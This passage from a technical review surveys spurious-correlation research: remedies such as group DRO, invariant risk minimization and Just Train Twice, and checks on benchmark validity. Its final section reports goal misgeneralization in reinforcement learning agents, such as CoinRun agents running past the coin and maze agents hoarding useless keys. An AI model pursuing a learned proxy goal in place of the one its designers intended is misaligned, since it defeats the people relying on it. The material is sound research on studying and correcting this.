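The cue's weight *w* is at least 0.8 when conflict cases are rare and *r* is 0.01, but at most 0.11 when they are common and *r* is 0.9. Reversing the cue changes the classifier's score by 2*w*, so a weight of 0.8 is enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into a wrong one.

The statistical reason is that training is slow to reduce the cue's influence, even in the simplest version of the task. The first training steps increase the cue's weight in proportion to 2λ − 1, where λ is the fraction of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. Later steps could make that weight unimportant, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. With exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy here, the cue's weight settles at ½ ln(λ/(1 − λ)), or about 1.1 at 90% agreement. The core feature's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm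 of training time, so halving the cue's relative influence requires roughly squaring the training time.

To isolate the statistical effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with a matching cue and one with an opposing cue. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the opposing ones ten to one. Exact duplicates add no new hard cases, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still became more vulnerable to changes in the cue, on both digits and photographs of objects.

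Based on these results, the share of conflict cases and their number should both matter. The statistical effect depends on the share, and the geometric effect depends on how many different conflict cases there are. Copying the existing conflict cases would correct only the statistical effect.

### Model size

This limit on copying also helps explain why larger models can do worse. Sagawa and colleagues studied overparameterized models, which are larger than needed to fit every training case. They used reweighting, which gives each group the same total influence on the loss, much as copying the rare cases would. On the hair-colour task, the narrowest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks wide enough to fit every training case fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, they computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from the output of a fixed pretrained network and trained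 a simple classifier on them. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 features and was at most 57.6% once the classifier could fit every training case. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

Reweighting increases the penalty for errors on the conflict cases. A small model can't memorise these cases, so it has to use the core feature to get them right, but a large model can memorise them, and reweighting then has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues show that linear models that can fit all the training cases converge to the same maximum-margin classifier with or without reweighting.

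The researchers then balanced the groups by discarding majority cases, which left only 3.4% of the hair-colour data. A large network trained on what remained reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, with about the same average accuracy as the small reweighted network. On the reduced datasets, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. They also did better in a simulation that replaced the cue with noise, which confirms that the cue was responsible for the damage.

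Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion and advised developers who don't know the groups to use larger pretrained models. They varied the width and depth of several kinds of image network and of the language model BERT, and trained them without reweighting. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, but size made no significant difference on two tasks with photographs of celebrities. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size on any task.

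Most of the conflict comes from the difference in training method. Sagawa and colleagues also found that without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. Small models have an advantage over large ones only if reweighting has first pushed them towards the core feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise notes that the harm from increasing model size appeared under reweighting. It analyses ordinary training without reweighting, and proves that some reliance on a cue can lower the error on data resembling the training set.

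The experiments also differ in how noisy the core feature is. In the main simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature had 100 times the cue's noise variance, so a model that used only the core feature would have had many cases to memorise. This difference in noise could also explain why size had opposite effects in Sreekumar and Boddeti's windmill and cluster experiments.

The gains from size in Pham and colleagues' experiments may also come more from pretraining than from capacity. A larger pretrained network has usually learned better features before training on the new task, and the networks without pretraining did not improve with size. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), which studies how fine-tuning affects worst-group accuracy, finds that larger models generally do better if they have suitable pretraining and the classes are balanced, but can do worse in some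 other cases.

### Pretraining

A network trained from scratch has to learn the cue and the core feature at the same time, and learning the easier one can hinder learning the other. Pretraining can teach a network the core feature in advance. Qiu and colleagues compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on two-part images, in which a truck or a car was the core feature and a simpler picture, such as a handwritten digit, was the cue. The networks trained from scratch relied heavily on the cue, especially when it was simple. Those pretrained on ordinary photographs relied on it little throughout training, and making the cue simpler or raising its agreement rate had little effect. On Waterbirds, networks trained from scratch failed to learn the core feature at all.

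Pretraining doesn't always protect this well. Kirichenko and colleagues also used pretrained networks, but these still relied on the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The type of cue could explain the difference. Ordinary photographs contain trucks and cars but few handwritten digits, so pretraining on them mainly teaches the core feature of the two-part images. Ordinary photographs also contain both birds and landscapes, so pretraining makes both the core feature and the cue in Waterbirds easier to extract.

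A similar explanation could apply to the celebrity photographs, where Pham and colleagues found no benefit from larger pretrained models. Pretraining to recognise objects may teach little about hair colour. Neither study tested these explanations directly, because doing so would require controlling what the pretraining data contained.

### Learning rate and training length

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher rates reduced reliance on spurious cues. Their tests used parities, coloured digits, pairs of digits, corrupted photographs and other data with planted cues, at conflict rates of 2.5% or 10%. They trained models, including fully connected and convolutional networks, until the models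 fitted every training case. Accuracy on test sets where the cue was uninformative generally rose with the learning rate, until training became unstable. A pretrained attention-based network showed the same pattern on Waterbirds and on the hair-colour task. The main graphs rescale each measure to its own range, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The proposed explanation is that large steps make a network overconfident. Early in training, the network follows the cue and gets the conflict cases wrong. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it soon gives these wrong answers with high confidence, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily. The arithmetic of gradient starvation shows how strong the effect can be. At a conflict rate of 2.5%, there are 39 matching cases for every conflict case. If the network follows the cue at odds of 39 to 1, which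 is the best possible confidence, the two kinds of case push equally hard in opposite directions. If it overshoots to odds of 400 to 1, the conflict cases supply 91% of the total push, all of it against the cue.

Consistent with this account, Barsbey and colleagues found that, across training runs, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflict cases during training. A direct test would have to change that share without changing the learning rate. The explanation also implies that a high learning rate should help much less if the cue matches every label, because there would be no conflict cases to produce confident errors.

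The same study compared the learning rate with other settings, including batch size, momentum, penalties on large weights and a loss function that emphasises difficult cases. High learning rates matched or beat these at combining accuracy, compressibility (how well a network works after some of its parts are removed) and use of the core feature. On photographs without a planted cue, networks trained with high learning rates also relied less on backgrounds.

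Longer training is less dependable. It worked for Qiu and colleagues when the network received an endless supply of new cases, because the network could not memorise the conflict cases and kept making errors on them. With a fixed dataset, the network can memorise these cases, and they no longer push it towards the core feature. On the crescents, training longer can leave a shortcut in place once the loss is close to zero. In the task analysed by Nagarajan and colleagues, the cue eventually becomes irrelevant, but at a logarithmic rate that makes waiting impractical.

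### Labels from a weaker model

In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger "student" model is trained on labels from a weaker "teacher" model instead of labels from the dataset. Researchers study this partly because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) asked whether this still happens when the data contain a misleading cue.

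Two conflict rates matter in this set-up, one in the labelled data that train the teacher and one in the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student. For a regression problem in which both models have adequate features but the student's are more efficient, the researchers proved that the student outperforms its teacher if the two rates are equal and it has enough data. If the rates differ, its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. For example, if matching and conflict cases look different enough to the teacher, a student whose data contain 10% conflict cases can do worse than a teacher trained with 40%, however much data the student has.

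They then tested teacher-student pairs drawn from five pretrained image models on four datasets, including Waterbirds and photographs of cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds. They trained only the final classifier of each model. If the teacher had learned from balanced data, a higher conflict rate in the student's data improved the student. If the teacher had learned from the original imbalanced data, the student still outperformed the teacher when the student's data were equally imbalanced. But as the student's data became more balanced, its advantage over the unchanged teacher shrank, which means the student was getting worse.

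Balancing the data increases a student's reliance on a cue when a biased teacher supplies the labels, although it is one of the most reliable ways to reduce that reliance when the labels are correct. This is probably because the teacher makes most of its mistakes on conflict cases, so adding more of them gives the student more wrong labels that follow the cue.

Liu and colleagues trained the student again on the cases where it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the teacher's label less severely. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 21.1% in relative terms. When the teacher was biased and the student's data were balanced, selecting confident cases removed many of the conflict cases, which brought the student's data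 closer to the mix the teacher had trained on.

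## Comparing remedies and checking the benchmark itself

The best-known remedies for reliance on a spurious cue change how a network trains, and they differ in what information about the data they require. A remedy that requires a label for the cue in every image is of little use to a developer who doesn't know what the cue is.

| Remedy | What it changes | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | How often each group appears in training | The group of every training case |
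| Group DRO | How much each group's errors count, with updates during training | The group of every training case |
| Invariant risk minimization | Adds a penalty on rules that work differently in different environments | The environment each training case came from |
| Just Train Twice | Repeats the cases that a first network got wrong | Groups for a small validation set only |

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts last-layer retraining in the same class as Just Train Twice because both need group labels only for validation data.

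### How the remedies work

To balance groups, Joshi and colleagues fill every training batch with equal numbers of examples from each combination of label and cue. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then appears about 62 times as often as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The background no longer predicts the label, so using it gives a network no advantage on average. Reweighting has the same aim, but gives examples from small groups more weight in the loss instead of repeating them.

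These weights are fixed in advance, even if one group turns out to be much harder than another. Group DRO adjusts them as training proceeds. Its objective is

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> (average loss on group *g*)

where θ stands for the network's weights. The procedure alternates between raising the weight of groups with high loss and adjusting the network to reduce the weighted loss.

Sagawa and colleagues found that this often fails if the network is large enough to fit every training case. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. They got much better results by preventing a perfect fit, either with a far stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images:

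| | Waterbirds, plain training | Waterbirds, group DRO | Hair colour, plain training | Hair colour, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to a near-perfect fit | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions made plain training worse. A network that can't fit every training example has to get some wrong, and plain training keeps the average loss low by letting those errors fall in the rare groups.

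Invariant risk minimization doesn't need anyone to label the cue. It needs training data from at least two environments in which the cue's agreement rate differs. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cow photographs from two countries, with green pastures in 80% of one set and 90% of the other. They divide the network into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a final classifier *w*. If *R<sup>e</sup>* is the average loss in environment *e*, the objective is

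minimise Σ<sub>e</sub> *R<sup>e</sup>*(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* must be the best classifier for Φ in every environment at once

On Colored MNIST, a representation that contains only colour violates this condition because no single classifier is best in both training sets. The best classifier would predict the label from colour with 80% confidence in the first set and 90% in the second. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in each set, so one classifier based on shape can be best in both.

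Checking the condition directly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another. The practical version therefore lets Φ produce the prediction itself, fixes *w* at 1, and adds a penalty if rescaling the prediction would reduce the loss in any environment:

Σ<sub>e</sub> [ *R<sup>e</sup>*(Φ) + λ · (slope of *R<sup>e</sup>*(*w* · Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

Suppose a network follows colour with 85% confidence. It is overconfident in the first set and underconfident in the second, so neither slope is zero. With cross-entropy, the two squared slopes add up to about 0.015, while following colour instead of shape reduces the total loss by about 0.28. The penalty therefore makes this colour rule worse than the shape rule only if λ is above about 19. According to *Fishr*, the original experiment used a λ of about 91,257, selected by a random search over 50 settings.

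The simplification can also make the predictor worse. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two binary features, one for the digit and one for the colour. For some environments of this kind, a version of invariant risk minimization whose final classifier is a single number learns a worse predictor than plain training does.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses the fact that networks often learn an easy cue before the core feature. It trains a first network briefly and records the training cases it gets wrong. If the network has mostly learned the cue by then, these will mostly be conflict cases. A second network then trains on data in which these cases are repeated many times. The method still needs a small validation set with group labels to choose how long to train the first network and how often to repeat its errors.

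### Comparisons under equal tuning

Published results for these remedies are hard to compare because research teams use different networks and put different amounts of effort into tuning. Some recent work still copies scores for competing methods from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods, as *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) does where possible.

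*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), introduced DomainBed, a shared test for methods that learn from several environments. They ran nine methods, including plain training, on seven image datasets. In each test, they hid one environment, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average.

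That average reveals little about planted cues, because Colored MNIST was the only one of the seven datasets in which the relation between a feature and the label was designed to change between environments. On that dataset, the result depended on how the researchers chose each method's settings:

| Data used to choose settings | Plain training | Invariant risk minimization | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
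| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 32.2% |
| Images from the hidden test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

(Group DRO here treats each environment as a group, so it never learns which images are conflict cases.)

Each score averages three tests, each with a different environment hidden during training. When the hidden environment is one where colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time, the training data include the reversed environment, so colour agrees with the label in only about half of the pooled images. A network should then learn the shape and score up to 75%. When the reversed environment is hidden, a network that follows colour scores 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is about 53%, close to every score in the top row, so none of the three methods had overcome the colour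 cue when the reversed environment was hidden.

Invariant risk minimization did much better when the researchers chose its settings on images from the test environment. They couldn't have found those settings using held-out training images, because a network that follows colour scores 85% on such images and one that follows shape scores 75%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept tuning on the test environment as a valid way to compare methods, and they argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

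Joshi and colleagues compared remedies with their software SpuCo and tuned all of them on validation images with group labels. Plain training was a strong baseline. With a pretrained network on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 65.7% in the basic version, 74.9% with data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and 80.1% when they also stopped training early. Just Train Twice scored 83.1% but took five to six times as much computation. Joshi and colleagues chose the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images, so even plain training with early stopping used group labels. This choice probably also explains why stopping early helped here but hurt plain training in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, who stopped after a fixed number of passes through the training data.

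For a harder test, Joshi and colleagues made SpuCoAnimals from ordinary photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and large dogs. The cue is the background, which is land or water for the birds and indoor or outdoor for the dogs. Matching cases outnumber conflict cases by 20 to 1, and the networks start from random weights.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) later compared methods using the same pretrained network and optimiser for each, and always kept the network from the end of training. The table shows worst-group accuracy in both studies. Where Joshi and colleagues tried several versions of plain training or group balancing, it shows the best one.

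| Remedy | Waterbirds (Joshi and colleagues) | SpuCoAnimals (Joshi and colleagues) | Waterbirds (Alavi) | Hair colour (Alavi) | Spawrious one-to-one (Alavi) | Spawrious many-to-many (Alavi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.1% | 9.5% | 74.1% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1% | 11.8% | 80.6% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 36.7% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
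| Group balancing | 88.1% | 49.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.6% | 42.6% | 92.2% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

The remedies that train on group labels did better than Just Train Twice on every dataset, usually by a wide margin. On Spawrious, Just Train Twice did no better than plain training.

Group balancing is simpler than group DRO, but it did better in both columns of Joshi and colleagues' results. They suggest this is because their version of group DRO also draws each batch equally from every group. The few conflict cases appear so often in training that the network soon fits them, and their loss drops below that of the large groups. Group DRO then moves weight back to the large groups, where the cue predicts the label.

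On SpuCoMNIST, a dataset of digits on coloured patches, Just Train Twice was unreliable when the cue was harder to learn. With the most variable patches, its worst-group accuracy averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 43.7 points, compared with 86.4% for plain training. The method gives extra weight to the examples that a first network gets wrong. If that network learns the cue slowly, there may be no point in training when its errors are mainly examples where the cue conflicts with the label.

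Mislabelled images harmed every remedy tested. With the largest patch, wrong labels on only 0.1% of the images lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9% for group DRO, from 76.4% to 64.4% for Just Train Twice and from 76.8% to 64.2% for group balancing. A mislabelled image usually has the colour that goes with its true class, so it looks like a conflict case for the class on its label. Real conflict cases made up 0.5% of the data, so there was about one false conflict case for every five real ones. The remedies gave extra weight to both.

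Alavi also tested a remedy that changes the images instead of reweighting them. The model trains on copies in which the suspected cue is different, such as the same bird against another background. With exact background swaps, this remedy reached 94.0% on Waterbirds without group labels. With edits from an image generator, it reached 80.0%, mainly because the generator often failed to change the background.

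### Benchmarks that rank the remedies differently

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that which remedy looks best depends heavily on the benchmark. They took worst-group accuracies from SubpopBench, a 2023 comparison of 22 methods, and computed how well scores on one benchmark predicted scores on another. Waterbirds scores were only mildly correlated with scores on the hair-colour task, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in various contexts. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

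Differences between the top methods can be too small to give a stable ranking, but scores varied about as much on NICO++ (standard deviation 5.8 points) as on Waterbirds (6.2 points). Which method is best is less certain, because a different method came first on Waterbirds in the researchers' own runs.

They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

1. Plain training must do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to remedy.
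2. Different methods must get different scores.
3. The benchmark must rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

To apply the third criterion, they need a measure of how far the cue is responsible for a benchmark's difficulty. They train one network in the ordinary way and another with reweighted groups, and compare how much probability each gives to the correct labels in the worst test group:

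*K* = log [ *P*(correct labels | reweighted network) / *P*(correct labels | plain network) ]

*K* is high if discouraging the network from using the cue helps a lot. It was 2.39 for the hair-colour task and 1.32 for Waterbirds. For NICO++ it was −0.47, which means the reweighted network did worse than the plain one. The photographs in NICO++ may be difficult for reasons other than the cue, in which case a remedy for spurious cues would help little.

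Most of the benchmarks agreed more with benchmarks that had a similar *K*, as the third criterion requires. MultiNLI did not, although it met the first two criteria. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, failed all three. The third criterion is somewhat circular, because *K* measures how much reweighting helps, and several of the ranked methods are forms of reweighting. Two benchmarks with a similar *K* are therefore likely to give those methods similar scores.

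Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute *K* for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In five of eight trials, this choice did at least as well as choosing by average score across benchmarks. This is weak evidence, and most of the differences were only a point or two. Simple reweighting, resampling and group DRO scored consistently well across benchmarks, which may be the more useful result. All three methods require group labels, as does computing *K*.

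### Two cues at once

Waterbirds has one intended spurious cue, the background. To study what happens when there are several, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, where the task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2022). They pasted each car onto an urban or country scene and added an object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The scene and the object each match the car type in 95% of the training images. The two cues are independent given the car type, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is about 20 of the 8,000 training images (the total is from the paper's 2023 supplement).

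Li and colleagues used average accuracy on data like the training set as a baseline, and measured how far accuracy fell below it when the background, the object or both did not match the car. The table gives these drops in percentage points.

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
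| Group DRO with background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

Group DRO reduced the drop for the labeled cue but more than doubled the drop for the unlabeled one. The result of Just Train Twice reversed when its first network trained for two passes instead of one, because that network learned the two cues at different times. After one pass, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Its early errors were therefore mostly on images with a misleading background, and its later errors were more often on images with a misleading object.

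Worst-group accuracy can hide the fact that a remedy has reduced reliance on one cue but increased it on another, because the worst group is usually the one where both cues mislead. In Alavi's runs on UrbanCars, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2%, but the drop in accuracy when objects were misleading grew to 16.4 points.

Li and colleagues interpret a wider drop as stronger reliance on the remaining cue, but Alavi's analysis of a linear model shows that the drop can widen even if that reliance stays the same. In the model, each feature has a fixed weight, which is added to the score for the right label if the feature points to that label and subtracted if it misleads. Suppose the core feature has weight 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. If only the object misleads, the score is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the model classifies the image correctly. A remedy that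 removes the background's contribution lowers the score to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the answer becomes wrong although the object's weight hasn't changed. If both cues mislead, the same remedy raises the score from −3.5 to −0.5, and the answer is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, even though it can harm particular groups.

Alavi tested cue randomisation on Waterbirds images that had a watermark as a second cue. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised it to 98.2%.

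Ordinary photographs can also contain several cues. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test images reduced a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but slightly increased the effect of the watermark. Their remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and combines the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, it cut the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but it requires the developer to know every cue in advance.

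### A checklist for benchmark results

Four faults can make a remedy look better, or a benchmark more informative, than it is.

1. *The remedy relied on group labels that would not exist in practice.* *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that even methods designed to work without group labels ultimately use them to choose the final model. A sign of this fault is that the advantage disappears when researchers choose settings by average validation accuracy, or on validation data with as few conflict cases as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses validation data of this second kind and warns that easier set-ups overestimate how robust the remedies are.

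2. *Pretrained features already solve the task.* The sign is that the remedies stop working when the network starts from random weights. On Waterbirds, none of the methods that Joshi and colleagues trained this way exceeded 51.9% worst-group accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Even exact group balancing reached only about 51%. High scores on Waterbirds may therefore measure how well a remedy selects existing features, not whether it helps a network learn new ones. Alavi found a large difference between the two on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted cues. Starting from random weights, training the whole network on edited images gave 71.3% worst-group accuracy, but retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network gave 19.0%.

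3. *The cue is too weak to tempt the network.* In this case plain training already does well on conflict cases. With the smallest coloured patch in SpuCoMNIST, plain training reached 97.0% worst-group accuracy, and group DRO, Just Train Twice and group balancing all scored slightly lower. Such a test can show that a remedy does no harm, but not that it works.

4. *Only one cue is present, or the researchers measure only one.* A single worst-group score with no separate result for each cue is a warning sign. To check, researchers can add a second cue with its own agreement rate, leave it out of the group labels, and measure accuracy separately on images where only that cue misleads.

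## Reinforcement learning agents that pursue the wrong target

Reinforcement learning agents learn from rewards instead of labelled answers. In games, they train on many *levels*, which are randomly generated maps. The experimenter plants a misleading cue by building the levels so that a simpler aim, such as running to the right, earns the same reward as the intended goal. This simpler aim is called the proxy goal, and the conflict rate is the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour.

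A level cannot expose a proxy goal if every policy (rule for choosing moves) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, defines a *conflict level* as one where some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible score on the intended goal by more than a set amount, *C*. A maze whose walls cut the mouse off from its cheese is not a conflict level, wherever the cheese lies, because every policy scores zero on the intended goal and training has nothing to correct.

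An agent's score is harder to interpret than a classifier's. A classifier that follows colour is wrong whenever colour contradicts the label, but an agent heading for the wrong place may still collect the reward on the way.

An agent's actions also affect which situations it encounters. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cleared almost all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. The agent's own skill caused this distribution shift, without any outside change to the environment.

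### Defining the failure

To decide whether an agent in a new environment is pursuing a goal or has merely broken down, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path τ through a level. One is that the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function *R*. The other is that it comes from a "device", a fixed rule *d* that turns observations into moves without any aim:

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

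*p*<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>d</sub> *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Here η is the prior weight on each reward function or rule. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and *p*<sub>agent</sub> is larger than *p*<sub>device</sub> on average over its trajectories.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the agent explanation was roughly eight million times more probable than the device explanation. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the device explanation was more probable. The researchers constructed these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained networks. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For their video games, they instead proposed a plausible proxy goal and checked that the agent's behaviour fitted it.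 *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define what counts as low reward.

Shah and colleagues' definition is looser in other ways, but it also requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Suppose an agent has only ever needed to run right, and it skilfully runs past a coin. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this can count as goal misgeneralization even if the agent has no idea how to turn back. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it counts only if the agent could quickly learn to fetch the coin, and otherwise it is a failure of capability.

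In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) use a simpler test. The agent's behaviour must nearly maximise the true reward in training but not in testing, and must nearly maximise some other reward in both. As written, this is too easy to satisfy, because for any behaviour one can define a function that rewards exactly those moves. Even an agent that breaks down completely in testing would qualify. The formula above largely avoids this problem by averaging over reward functions, which gives a contrived reward little weight.

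An agent's goal can also be partly wrong. In another game from Shah and colleagues, the agent gained a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields that destroy monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. It gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but more than an agent that always put shields first would have. Training never rewarded collecting a shield, but the 25-step episodes provided too little evidence against valuing shields for their own sake. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

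### CoinRun

The best-known test uses a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, and the coin, the only source of reward, is at the far right, with obstacles between them. A level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. The game's designers wanted to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels, but the reward was confounded, because an agent that reached the right-hand end also got the coin.

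Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the smallest share they tried above zero, and larger shares reduced it further. Getting the coin and going right conflicted in only some of these levels, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the route to the right.

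The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization, and states that the agent ignored the coin. However, the coin may have had some influence. Langosco and colleagues counted how often an agent missed the coin and reached the end, and compared this with a baseline for a policy that cannot see the coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end did so less often than this baseline.

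When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin. The agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it survived to run into more coins. An equally skilled agent that can't see the coin would be a better control, because the script also lacks the trained agent's skill at survival.

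In one run, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it. The agent did much worse than its average coin rate of 59% when the coin was out of its way. If it got every coin that the script got, it collected only about 8% of the others (3.63 out of 44.5). Most of the coins it collected could have come from levels where running right was enough.

The same study suggests that the agent already had much of the skill needed to get the coin, because it improved quickly with further training. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 test levels without reward and used a proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. After a person chose the second, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps, 0.05% of the original training, and its coin rate rose to 71.70%. An agent that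 pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. The algorithm is hard to judge as a remedy without knowing how it works.

Even "run to the right" is only one possible description of what these agents learned. Each agent has an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from various stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no detectable difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so inspecting only the critic would have identified the wrong proxy goal.

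### Cheese, corners and keys

A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues used mazes in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in testing, wherever the cheese was. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Agents found cheese elsewhere in the maze more often as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

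This surprised the researchers because the corner no longer perfectly predicted reward. One likely reason for the behaviour is that going to the corner first takes little extra time when the cheese is a few squares away, so the agent is barely penalised for pursuing the proxy goal on such levels.

A proxy goal can also be a necessary step towards the intended one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was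 already carrying. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to value keys more easily because it came across them more often than it earned rewards.

### How rare conflict levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simpler versions of these tasks in 13-by-13 mazes so they could vary the conflict rate over a much wider range. They tested rates of 0%, 0.001% to 10%, and 100%. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the chosen mixture, and every test level came from the conflict generator.

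| Task | Proxy goal | Conflict levels | Ordinary training misgeneralized |
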